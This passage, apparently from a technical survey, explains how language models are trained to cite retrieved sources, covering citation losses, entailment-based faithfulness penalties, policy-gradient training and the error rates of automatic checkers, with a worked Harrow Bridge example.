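A model may cite nothing. If $M$ contains only labelled markers, a sentence without a citation adds nothing to the citation loss. Only the text part of the loss covers the choice to leave it uncited, so a heavy weight on markers could push the model towards citing everywhere. The fix is to include in $M$ every position where a citation could appear and to treat "no citation" as one more option.

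*C$^2$-Cite* (2026) separates the decision to cite from the choice of source. During fine-tuning, a binary cross-entropy loss trains a component called a router to predict whether a citation comes next. A second cross-entropy loss, over the numbered sources, trains the choice of source. The arithmetic is the same as before, but in two steps. If the model cites with a probability of 0.8 and then gives [1] a probability of 0.6, the chance of [1] is 0.48. The loss is 0.73, of which 0.22 comes from deciding to cite and 0.51 from choosing [1]. A developer can therefore see which decision went wrong and weight the two losses separately.

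Some sentences are acceptable with or without a citation. *ReCite* labels each place for a citation as mandatory or optional, and with a set of labels, "no citation" could be one of the valid choices at an optional place. *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write long research reports, handles uncited claims through its reward. A language model acting as judge gives a cited claim 1 if the source fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 1 if the judge decides it needed no citation and 0 if it needed one. If the judge is right, the model therefore gains nothing by leaving out a citation that a claim needs, but it does raise its score by dropping a citation with partial or no support from a claim that needs none.

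### Where labels come from

People can write the labels, but it takes time. For a set of regulatory documents, three compliance experts linked each requirement to its supporting passage, with an exact quotation. To reduce this work, *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used hand-labelled examples to fine-tune a model that judges quality. Other models generated many cited answers, the quality model removed the poor ones, and the final system was trained on the rest and the hand-labelled examples. AGREE needs no human labels because an entailment checker attaches the citations.

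Published writing is another source of labels, since its authors have already chosen what to cite. *ScholarCopilot* (2025) uses citations in academic papers to train a model that writes text and looks up references as it goes. When the model needs a reference, it produces a special token, and the software compares that token's internal representation with those of candidate papers. During training, a contrastive loss moves the token's representation closer to that of the cited paper and further from those of other papers. The total loss is the ordinary text loss plus a weighted contrastive loss.

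Papers that the same author cited elsewhere are the most useful wrong candidates in this scheme because they deal with similar subjects, but they are also the most likely to support the sentence. If one does, the contrastive loss affects it the same way the single-label loss affects [3].

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid one citation in each of a set of passages from computer-science papers and trained a model to find the missing reference by searching an index of scholarly papers. They used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the paper the author had cited and 0 for any other, even a suitable one. After training on only 350 passages, Qwen3-4B found the cited paper for 59.8 per cent of 299 test passages, up from 49.4 per cent.

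Most of the improvement came from searching. After training, the cited paper appeared in the search results 68.1 per cent of the time, up from 58.6 per cent. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7 per cent of the time, up from 84.2 per cent. Only this selection step resembles choosing among fixed passages.

The study gives no clear evidence that a single label makes results more repeatable. Across three runs, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 1.5 to 0.2 percentage points on the main test but rose from 1.1 to 3.2 on a set of biomedical passages. Three runs is a small sample, and runs with similar accuracy may still cite different papers. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller evaluation could also accept other appropriate sources.

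Labels from any of these methods contain mistakes. When Choi and colleagues checked 100 of their automatically collected examples, ten linked the citation to the wrong record and one was unusable. After they corrected the process, 99 of another 100 examples passed.

The effect of such mistakes depends on their pattern. The single-label loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs. If a tenth of the labels on opening-date sentences wrongly point to [2], a perfectly trained model will cite [2] a tenth of the time when it samples. Greedy decoding will still choose [1] as long as the wrong labels are a minority. But if the labelling software usually confuses the start of construction with the opening, greedy decoding will cite [2] every time.

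Rare wrong labels have a disproportionate effect. Suppose the model already gives [1], the correct source, a probability of 0.99 and [2] a probability of 0.01. A correct label raises the score of [1] by 0.01 units, while a label of [2] lowers it by 0.99, so one wrong label cancels the effect of 99 correct ones.

Training on labels from a model can also pass its biases to the new model. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found that on a set of biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8 per cent of citations went to the first two documents. A developer who used such output as labels would need to shuffle the documents or filter the citations first.

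### Claims that the examples never contain

Even with perfect labels, the citation loss only trains the model to cite sources for claims in the example answers. In the example, the bridge opened in 1932, and the model learns what to cite after that sentence. In use, the model writes its own sentences, and if it writes that the bridge opened in 1929, it has to choose a marker in a situation that training never covered.

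It would be best for the model to cite nothing or not make the claim. But if nearly every factual sentence in the examples ends with a marker, the model has learned to add one, and [2] is an obvious candidate because it contains "1929". This would happen even if the citation loss were close to zero on every training example, because its terms are conditioned on the wording before the marker and so do not lower the probability of the false claim.

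AGREE reduces the gap by sampling its training answers from the model itself, so the claims at least resemble what the model tends to write. Keeping only the best-supported answers leaves the worst claims out of training, though. Testing the model's own claims requires something that reads them after the model has written them, and that is the purpose of the faithfulness penalty. (Some rewards turn the conditioning round and measure how likely the answer is given its sources.)

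### A quotation loss in a regulatory system

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of an added likelihood term for evidence. Its system, DetailDPO, reads safety regulations and decides whether a facility complies. For every requirement it lists, it must name a document and segment and quote the relevant words.

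Its 322 documents include Chinese standards, American and European regulations, and 150 synthetic texts. The software that generated the synthetic texts also wrote their labels, which people checked by sampling. The team turned this material into 13,000 preference pairs, 10,000 of them for training. The two answers in a pair are identical except for one detail, such as a pressure limit of 70 or 75 megapascals, or "shall" in place of "should". DPO on such pairs concentrates training on the words that differ. To this the team added a term for the quotations:

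$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quote}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{quote}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(q_j \mid x, d_j, s_j)$$

Here an answer has $n$ labelled pieces of evidence, and $q_j$, $d_j$ and $s_j$ are the quotation, document and segment of piece $j$. The term averages over pieces but not over the words within each piece, so a long quotation counts for more than a short one.

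The document and segment are to the right of the bar, so the model receives them as given. In the Harrow Bridge example, this would train the model to write "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge" when given [2] as the source, but it would not directly train the model to choose [2]. The term is closely related to the citation loss, but it covers what the model writes after the source is chosen.

These results come from removing one part of the system at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. Evidence F1 combines the precision and recall of the citations, measured against the experts' labels. The detail error rate is the share of details that the model got wrong.

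| Version | Evidence F1 | Detail error rate | Correct compliance decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Without the quotation term | 0.66 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Without the one-detail pairs | 0.64 | 0.15 | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.56 | 0.19 | 73% |
| No training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 65% |

The quotation term raised evidence F1 by 0.07 and barely changed the other scores, as expected for a term aimed at citations. The one-detail pairs contributed slightly more to evidence F1, even though Liu and colleagues designed them to prevent errors of detail. For the full system, evidence F1 had a standard deviation of 0.01 over three runs, so a gain of 0.07 is unlikely to be chance. But the gain comes from one model and one weight, and evidence F1 does not separate choosing the right segment from quoting it accurately. The quotation term may have improved only the quoting,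 or it may have indirectly improved the choice of segment through parameters that serve both tasks.

### How much is possible without a citation loss

A model can also produce better citations without further training. Yeginbergen and colleagues asked models for a document number and an exact quotation after every claim, as DetailDPO does, but did not train them to provide these. They compared instructions alone with two kinds of software support. The first, constrained decoding, blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the source. In the second, the model writes freely, and software then replaces each slightly inaccurate quotation with the closest match in the cited document.

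On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, replacing quotations raised Qwen3-8B's F1 for finding the right evidence from 12.8 to 61.9, while constrained decoding reached 55.1. Developers should therefore measure what simple repairs achieve before crediting a training loss with the same improvement.

The repairs did not work everywhere, and software can make a quotation match the document without ensuring that it is the right quotation. On the biomedical questions, replacing quotations raised Qwen3-8B's evidence F1 from 6.2 to 24.2, but its F1 for citing the right documents fell from 58.1 to 49.3. Gemma-3-12B's evidence F1 fell from 28.8 to 20.9.

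The comparison also included ReClaim, an earlier method that trains separate models to write claims and evidence. On the biomedical questions, it reached an evidence F1 of 44.0 with Qwen3-8B, well above either repair, but only 10.3 with Gemma-3-12B. The methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training, and Yeginbergen and colleagues say they did not explore fine-tuning for this kind of citation.

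### Citation probabilities as a guide to sources

A citation loss makes sense only if the probability of a citation marker is a good way to represent knowledge about sources. Buchmann and Gurevych compared this probability with other signals. They first built a benchmark, CiteControl, in which each question comes with about 20 source documents and the right evidence is known. It counts citations only for questions that the model answered correctly, so that wrong answers aren't mistaken for citation errors. When one document was enough, most models with more than 3 billion parameters cited it over 95 per cent of the time. When the answer required a chain of facts from several documents, GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, found only 87 per cent of the evidence.

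They then built Citention, a framework that gives every source several scores and keeps the highest-scoring sources. One score is the length-normalised probability of the marker. Another sums the model's attention to each source while it processes the answer, counting only the attention heads that were most informative on training examples. A third comes from Dragon, a separate retrieval model. A linear formula can combine the scores. The first number in each cell below is the average share of evidence found on CiteControl. The second is the share of statements that an entailment checker found supported by the top two sources, measured on two further tasks, answering questions about scientific articles and summarising government reports.

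| Model | Marker probability | Selected attention heads | Dragon | All scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 / 52.7 | 87.3 / 76.3 | 85.0 / 71.7 | 91.7 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 / 44.9 | 84.8 / 81.2 | 85.2 / 74.1 | 90.9 / 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 / 53.1 | 66.6 / 68.3 | 85.9 / 61.5 | 92.8 / 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 / 55.9 | 74.5 / 61.7 | 85.5 / 54.9 | 93.8 / 60.5 |

Marker probability was the best single score for the two Qwen models on CiteControl. It did worse than the selected attention heads everywhere else, by more than 36 points for Llama-3.3-70B on the additional tasks. Buchmann and Gurevych conclude that models encode more about their sources than their citations show.

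The comparison puts marker probability at a disadvantage, though, because any source that the model did not cite scores 0. If a model gives [1], [2] and [3] probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and writes [1], then [2] and [3] both score 0 despite their different probabilities. On CiteControl, the results for marker probability are identical to those for the written citations taken in order, so the probabilities added nothing to what the models had already written. A fairer test would use the probabilities of all the markers before the model writes one, and those are the probabilities that a citation loss changes. The models also received only instructions and three examples, with no fine-tuning for the task, so the results do not show how good their citation probabilities could become with training.

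## The faithfulness penalty: turning entailment judgements into a training signal

The faithfulness penalty covers the claims that the model writes itself, including false ones that never occur in the example answers, such as an opening date of 1929 for Harrow Bridge. An entailment checker reads each claim $c$ and returns the probability $s(E, c)$ that the evidence $E$ supports it. The penalty is one minus the average over the answer's set of claims $C$:

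$$\mathcal{P}(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(E, c)$$

Suppose an answer gives 1929 as the opening date and names Ada Lin as the designer, and the checker scores these claims 0.05 and 0.95 respectively. The penalty is 0.5. If the date were right and both claims scored 0.95, the penalty would be 0.05. A refusal has no claims to average, so a developer has to set its penalty separately.

### Claims, evidence and averages

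The formula does not specify what counts as a claim. Under ALCE's rule of one claim per sentence, a good checker gives "Harrow Bridge, which Ada Lin designed, opened in 1929" a score near 0, as if both halves were wrong. Splitting the sentence into a claim about the designer and a claim about the date gives one high score and one low score, which locates the mistake. But another language model usually does the splitting, and it can make errors. For example, it has to replace "it" in "It opened in 1932" with the name of the bridge before the claim can be checked. Other sentences contain nothing to check. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (Aly, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that begins with "Of course I can help!" A penalty that counts such sentences as claims discourages the model from writing harmless polite remarks.

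The developer also has to choose the evidence $E$. If $E$ contains all the retrieved passages, the penalty measures answer faithfulness, and "Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [3]" receives almost no penalty because [2] supports it. If $E$ contains only the cited passage, the penalty measures citation correctness, and the same sentence receives a high penalty because it cites the wrong passage.

Many checkers read at most 512 tokens, and five passages of 100 words usually exceed that. If the software truncates the evidence, it may remove the words that support a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that truncation inflates the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold, so they move a window across the whole passage instead.

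Another solution is to check each piece of evidence separately and keep the best score. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, do this with a checker that returns three probabilities, for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. For an answer with $L$ sentences $u_1, \dots, u_L$, their reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_{e}\big[w_{\text{ent}}P_{\text{ent}}(e, u_l) + w_{\text{neu}}P_{\text{neu}}(e, u_l) + w_{\text{con}}P_{\text{con}}(e, u_l)\big]$$

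where $e$ runs over the pieces of evidence. The large negative weight $w_{\text{con}}$ makes a contradicted sentence cost more than one that the evidence doesn't mention. The maximum partly undoes this, however. Passage [1] contradicts an opening date of 1929, but [2] neither confirms nor rules it out. The maximum therefore comes from [2], and the contradiction in [1] has no effect on the reward.

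Checking each passage separately also fails when a claim needs two passages. "Harrow Bridge, which Ada Lin designed, opened in 1932" needs [2] and one of the others, so every passage alone gets a low score. *CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, a sentence about air travel that combines a 50-kilogram limit for checked bags from one document with a 5-kilogram limit for hand luggage from another. Joining the cited passages, as ALCE does, avoids the problem as long as the combined text fits within the checker's input limit.

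The next choice is between graded scores and a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, raising a claim's score from 0.05 to 0.45 does not reduce the penalty. Thresholds also make it more common for all the responses in a group to get the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a training signal. Graded scores avoid both problems, but they are easy to misread. A score of 0.6 is the checker's confidence that the passage supports the claim, not the proportion of the claim that is supported.

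The average can hide a serious mistake. If four claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.77 and the penalty is only 0.23. Using the minimum instead of the mean gives a score of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.95.

| Scores of five claims | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| All at 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| All at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

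The mean is the same for an answer with one bad claim as for an answer whose claims are all slightly doubtful. Under the minimum, a model that corrects four of five equally bad claims still gets the same penalty. The minimum also magnifies the checker's errors. A checker that wrongly rejects one supported claim in ten, independently each time, would reject at least one claim in 41 per cent of fully supported five-claim answers. The mean is less sensitive to such errors, but a model can dilute a bad claim with safe ones. Five more claims at 0.95 would reduce the penalty in the first row from 0.23 to 0.14. The mean therefore seems better for training with an unreliable checker, and the minimum for a final check before an answer reaches a user.

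### Why the penalty can't simply be added to the loss

The obvious way to use the penalty is to add it to the loss for an example answer $y^*$, with some weight $\lambda$. This trains nothing. The example is fixed text, so the checker gives it the same score whatever the model's parameters $\theta$ are, and the derivative of a constant is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{P}(y^*)\big] = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

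If the example has a penalty of 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 2, the reported loss is 0.2 higher at every step, but every update is the same as before.

The penalty has to apply to text that the model writes. Its expected value does depend on the parameters, because they determine how probable each answer is:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\mathcal{P}(y)$$

No computer can add up this sum over every possible answer, so the model has to sample some. But sampling interrupts the calculation of the derivative, because the model turns its probabilities into a definite word, such as "1932", and the checker receives only that word. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the word and the score unchanged, but if the word does change, the score jumps.

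A standard identity gets around this. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the derivative of the sum is itself an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal{P}(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy-gradient formula. It requires the derivative of the answer's log-probability, which can be computed from the model, but it doesn't require the derivative of the penalty, only its value. The checker can therefore be any program that returns a number.

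Suppose the model writes "1932" with probability 0.6 and "1929" with probability 0.4, and the penalties are 0.05 and 0.95 respectively. The expected penalty is 0.41. The derivative with respect to the raw score of "1932" is 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.41), or −0.216. Training moves the score in the direction opposite to the derivative, so the score rises and "1932" becomes more probable.

An update from a single sample can go in the wrong direction. If the model writes "1932", the formula gives 0.05 × 0.4, or +0.02, and the update makes the correct date slightly less probable. Subtracting a baseline from the penalty reduces this noise without changing the average update. With a baseline of 0.41, a sample of "1932" contributes −0.144 and a sample of "1929" contributes −0.324, so both updates make the correct date more probable. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline.

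### Four ways to train on the scores

The simplest workaround is to fine-tune the model only on sampled answers that score above a threshold, much as AGREE does. The first update is equivalent to a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. After that, the two methods differ, because fine-tuning keeps using answers sampled from the original model.

Token weighting uses the checker to determine which words in a good answer matter most, and multiplies each token's loss term by a precomputed weight. The weights are constant during the update, so the gradient flows only through the log-probabilities.

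Preference pairs, the format Trust-Align uses, also use the bad answers. The checker scores two answers to the same question, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer in DPO. If the scores are 0.91 and 0.89, the order may be due to chance, so a developer should require a minimum gap between scores.

The last option is to use the score as a reward, which follows the policy-gradient formula directly. This needs the most computation, because the model has to generate new answers throughout training and the checker has to score them all. But the checker then scores the model's current mistakes, whereas a fixed collection of answers contains only mistakes from before training.

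### CaLF: filtering and token weights

Aly and colleagues combined filtering with token weights in CaLF, a method that needs only four example answers with citations, plus a larger set of questions, each with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. The model first writes a varied set of answers. CaLF then adds versions in which some sentences cite different passages, so that the checker has more combinations to choose from.

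An answer enters the training data only if its citation recall, citation precision and coverage of the expected facts all exceed a threshold, which adapts so that enough answers pass. Without the coverage condition, very short, safe answers would pass easily. After fine-tuning on the selected answers, the model writes new ones for another round, and this repeats until the share of answers that pass stops rising. On ASQA, most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

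The checker is AlignScore, a small model with 355 million parameters that returns a graded score. To find out which words affect that score, CaLF uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the word joins different subsets of the other words. In a sentence about an actor in *Planet of the Apes*, the actor's name therefore gets more weight than "of" or "was". CaLF rescales the values in each sentence to run from 0 to 1 and gives every citation marker a weight of 1. With $w_t$ as the weight of token $t$, the loss is

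$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CaLF}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Aly and colleagues compared CaLF with prompting alone and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same four examples. The table gives the F1 of ALCE's citation recall and precision, first for ASQA and then for ELI5.

| Model | Prompting | Ordinary fine-tuning | CaLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.9 / 38.2 | 55.0 / 48.7 | 70.4 / 66.5 |
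| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.3 / 19.5 | 66.7 / 49.9 | 76.2 / 66.0 |
| MistralOrca-7B | 55.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 57.7 | 81.5 / 73.1 |

On average, CaLF scored 34.1 points higher than prompting and 15.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Its answers also contained more of the expected facts that the passages supported, though the gain over the better of the other two methods was only 0.6 to 3.6 points.

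For MistralOrca-7B on ASQA, training on filtered answers raised citation recall from 57.5 to 75.8, and adding token weights raised it to 84.1. On ELI5, filtering added 4.2 points and the weights another 10.6. Every citation marker gets the maximum weight, so some of the gain from the weights may come from the extra emphasis on citations, as with a citation loss. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of the weights on factual words.

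Human judges who compared 180 answers from MistralOrca-7B confirmed that CaLF produced better citations. Their assessments gave it a citation F1 of 91.5, against 72.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. But they rated CaLF's answers on ELI5 as less informative, at 3.3 out of 5 against 4.13. Aly and colleagues attribute this to a weak retriever, because CaLF's answers kept to the retrieved passages even when those contained little of use.

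Factual accuracy improved less than citation support did. In a test on biographies, CaLF raised citation recall from 69.3 with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.7, but factual precision rose only from 78.7 to 83.4. Aly and colleagues suspected that retrieval errors were the reason. When they made the model decline to answer unless a passage title matched the person's name, factual precision rose to 88.9.

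### An entailment reward for summaries

Researchers trained summarisation models on entailment scores before cited answers became common, using the article as the source instead of retrieved passages. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 model by Li and others whose training reward was the summary's entailment score.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used entailment rewards in reinforcement learning. The rewards were reference-free, meaning the checker compared each summary with its article and needed no human-written summary. They set out to explore the trade-offs, since greater consistency may make summaries less informative or increase copying from the article.

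Summaries can lose information in this way because the penalty covers only the claims a text makes. "Harrow Bridge opened to traffic" would score close to 1 even though it omits the date. CaLF reduces this risk by also filtering for coverage, which the answer term handles in the general objective.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. CaLF's tests used small models from 2023, and Roit and colleagues worked on summaries. Later systems still check support but use the results differently. Ground-GRPO rewards correct answers as well as correct citations, and DR Tulu uses a language model as the judge. *Self-Correcting RAG* applies its NLI reward while the model answers, without changing any parameters. A tree search tries several continuations and uses the reward to decide which to pursue. Across six datasets, the search alone raised the average share of exactly correct answers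 from 25.8 to 31.2 per cent, but made answering slower.

### What checkers get wrong

Any of these methods can teach the model a checker's mistakes, and word overlap is a well-known cause of them. Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, built a classifier that labels claims about scientific papers as supported, overstated, only on the same topic or irrelevant. One claim attributed a training mechanism described in a paper to a different kind of system, but it shared so much wording with the paper that the classifier labelled it as supported with high confidence. The classifier made the same mistake with a claim that described adapters, which are software components, as hardware.

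A checker trained for the task makes few errors of this kind. In cross-validation, Li, Li and Wan's largest model classified only 28 of 1,133 unsupported claims as supported, or 2.5 per cent. It missed 61 of 1,029 supported claims, or 5.9 per cent. However, claims about the same paper could appear in both the training and the test data, so the true error rates may be higher.

On SciFact, a set of human-labelled scientific claims, word overlap was nearly useless for telling support from contradiction. Goo and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.064 between claims and supporting passages and 0.055 between claims and refuting ones. A checker called AttrScore-3B did better, with average scores of 0.83 for supported claims and 0.50 for refuted ones. But a graded penalty based on those scores would give refuted claims only half the full penalty on average.

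Partial support is harder still. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared seven automatic measures with human judgements of 12,681 statements and their citations. One statement is that Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania, is the most humid place in Australia. The cited page supports the claim about humidity but not the location.

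The best measure overall was AutoAIS, which uses the same kind of 11-billion-parameter entailment model as ALCE. Zhang and colleagues reported its ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen better-supported pair above a worse-supported one. Random scoring would give 50 per cent.

| Comparison | AutoAIS | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Full support against none | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Full support against partial | 82.3 | 75.9 |
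| Partial support against none | 74.2 | 79.9 |

Although BERTScore only measures how similar two texts are, it was better than AutoAIS at telling partial support from none. AutoAIS ranked an unsupported statement above a partly supported one roughly a quarter of the time, so a penalty based on it could reward a model for making a statement worse. Splitting statements into smaller claims should help, because each claim is more likely to have either full support or none.

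### Agreement with people and between checkers

Large language models can also serve as checkers, but they may accept too many unsupported statements. Xu, Wei and colleagues tested several on Chinese answers from a retrieval system, using a test set of 500 supported and 500 unsupported statements. GPT-4o correctly classified 96.2 per cent of the supported statements but only 71.6 per cent of the unsupported ones. For DeepSeek-v3, the figures were 99.4 and 39.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on examples of the task, reached 90.6 per cent accuracy overall, compared with 83.9 per cent for GPT-4o. These models are no longer current, but the comparison suggests a small checker with suitable training can outperform a much larger general model.

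Unsupported statements are rarer in practice than in the balanced test set, so a larger share of the checker's rejections would be wrong. Only about 9 per cent of the statements in the retrieval system's unselected output lacked support. With GPT-4o's error rates, 1,000 such statements would produce about 64 correct rejections and 35 false ones. If training reduced the share of unsupported statements to 2 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 14 correct rejections and 37 false ones. As a model improves, a growing share of its remaining penalty comes from the checker's mistakes.

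Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages from SciFact.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

GPT-4o was lenient on *CITECHECK*, but here it rejected more than half of the supported claims. The language, material and instructions differed, so a developer cannot assume that a checker's error rates on one task will be the same on another.

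The measured share of unsupported citations depends heavily on the checker. On the same answers from AI research assistants, it ranged from about 3 per cent with the most lenient checker to as much as 18 per cent with the strictest. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the increase to false rejections. They also compared three of the checkers on 300 cited sentences. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were supported but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which were not. Of the citations that one checker rejected, another accepted between 60 and 80 per cent.

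Yet these three checkers ranked claims about equally well, with ROC-AUC values between 87 and 90 per cent. Much of the difference in strictness therefore comes from where each one sets its threshold. This is a reason to use graded scores in reinforcement learning. If a checker lowers the scores of all the answers in a group by the same amount, their advantages in GRPO do not change, but a threshold could make them all fail.

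Adjusting the threshold on known mistakes helps only if the model makes similar ones. Goo and colleagues chose a threshold for AttrScore-3B that caught 90 per cent of unsupported citations in one dataset. Those citations pointed to irrelevant passages from the right paper, which were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. The same threshold caught only 37 per cent of the harder unsupported claims in SciFact. A model that has learned to stay on topic is more likely to make the harder kind of mistake, such as giving 1929 as the bridge's opening date.

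### When the same checker selects and grades

If the same checker selects the training answers and grades the trained model, its mistakes can look like progress. Suppose it wrongly accepts "Harrow Bridge opened in 1929 [2]" as supported by source 2. Training makes similar unsupported sentences more common, and the final evaluation counts them as supported.

Aly and colleagues measured this effect by running CaLF without token weights on ASQA, using four checkers. ALCE's usual model graded the results in every case. The middle column shows each checker's score on TRUE, a separate benchmark for judging factual consistency.

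| Checker used for selection | Score on TRUE benchmark | Citation F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based model | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| ALCE's own grading model | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Newer T5-based model | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Apart from ALCE's own model, better checkers gave better results. Given the results for the checkers just above and below it on the benchmark, ALCE's model should have produced a citation F1 of about 73. The actual score was eight or nine points higher, probably because selection and grading shared biases. This estimate is rough because it rests on four training runs, but the effect is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the other checkers. CaLF's main results avoid this problem because AlignScore selected the answers and a model with a different design and different training data graded them.

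*Self-Correcting RAG* is more exposed because RoBERTa-large-mnli both guides its search and grades its citations. With search alone, citation precision rose from 0.52 to 0.82, but some of this increase may only mean that the search found sentences that the model scores highly. The increase in exactly correct answers is stronger evidence because it is measured against reference answers, without using RoBERTa-large-mnli.

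*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) studied systems that shorten retrieved passages before the model reads them. One system wrote summaries, which the model then cited. On ASQA, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original text. A faithfulness penalty based on the summaries would therefore have missed most of the apparent citation errors.

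But the same NLI model both searched for the original sentences behind each summary and graded the citations against them. The search considered only ten candidates and required one of them to entail the summary by itself, so it could miss support spread over several sentences. Raising the search threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered the precision against the original text from 0.15 to 0.08. Mody repeated the analysis on 100 questions with ALCE's grading model in both roles and got 0.78 and 0.14. So the gap doesn't depend on one particular checker, but without human labels it's unclear how much of it is a real lack of support.

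## Combining the citation loss and the faithfulness penalty

The combined objective adds the citation loss and the faithfulness penalty to a loss for the answer itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}(\theta) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cite}}(\theta) + \lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal{P}(y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_f$ are the weights of the citation loss and the faithfulness penalty. The answer loss needs no separate weight, because only the relative weights of the three terms matter.

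One training step can compute an ordinary gradient for the first two terms from example answers, compute a policy gradient for the penalty from sampled answers, and add the two. A developer can instead score all three qualities on sampled answers and train entirely by reinforcement learning.

The citation loss can outweigh the faithfulness penalty even when the two have equal weights, because the penalty never exceeds 1 and the citation loss has no upper limit. For example, a labelled marker with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. If the developer sums the citation loss over the answer, it also grows with the number of markers, while the penalty is an average over claims. Dividing the summed loss by the number of markers removes that difference.

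### What each term misses

In the Harrow Bridge example, passages [1] and [3] give the opening date and [2] names the designer. Suppose the answer loss falls as an answer includes more of the expected facts, the citation loss covers only labelled markers, and the faithfulness penalty compares each claim with all three passages.

| Answer | Answer loss | Citation loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
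| "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [3]." | low | high | low |
| "The Harrow ferry stopped in 1932 [3]." | high | low | low |
| "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 [1]. Ada Lin designed Harrow Bridge [2]. Harrow Bridge is made of steel." | low | low | high |

Each answer has a fault that only one term detects. If the penalty used only the cited passages, it would also catch the wrong citation in the top row. The citation loss would then matter mainly for choosing between [1] and [3], but it would still give a more detailed signal, because it uses the probability of the right marker at every step, while the penalty depends on which marker the model samples.

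### When the label and the checker disagree

The citation loss and the penalty conflict when the labelled source does not support the sentence. Suppose labelling software has confused the start of construction with the opening and put [2] after "Harrow Bridge opened in 1932". The entailment checker gives the sentence a score of 0.05 with [2] and 0.95 with [1]. If the model chooses only between these two sources and gives [2] a probability of $p$, the two terms add up to

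$$-\lambda_c \ln p + \lambda_f\,(0.05 + 0.9p)$$

As $p$ rises, the citation loss falls and the penalty grows. Setting the derivative of their weighted sum to zero gives $p = \lambda_c / (0.9\lambda_f)$. With equal weights this is 1.11, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1. The sum is therefore still falling at $p = 1$, and the model learns to cite [2] every time, even though the checker rejects it. If the penalty has twice the weight of the citation loss, the model cites [2] 56 per cent of the time, and at ten times the weight it still cites it 11 per cent of the time.

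The penalty helps more against scattered mistakes. If a tenth of the labels wrongly point to [2] and the rest correctly point to [1], adding the penalty with equal weight lowers the share of wrong citations from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

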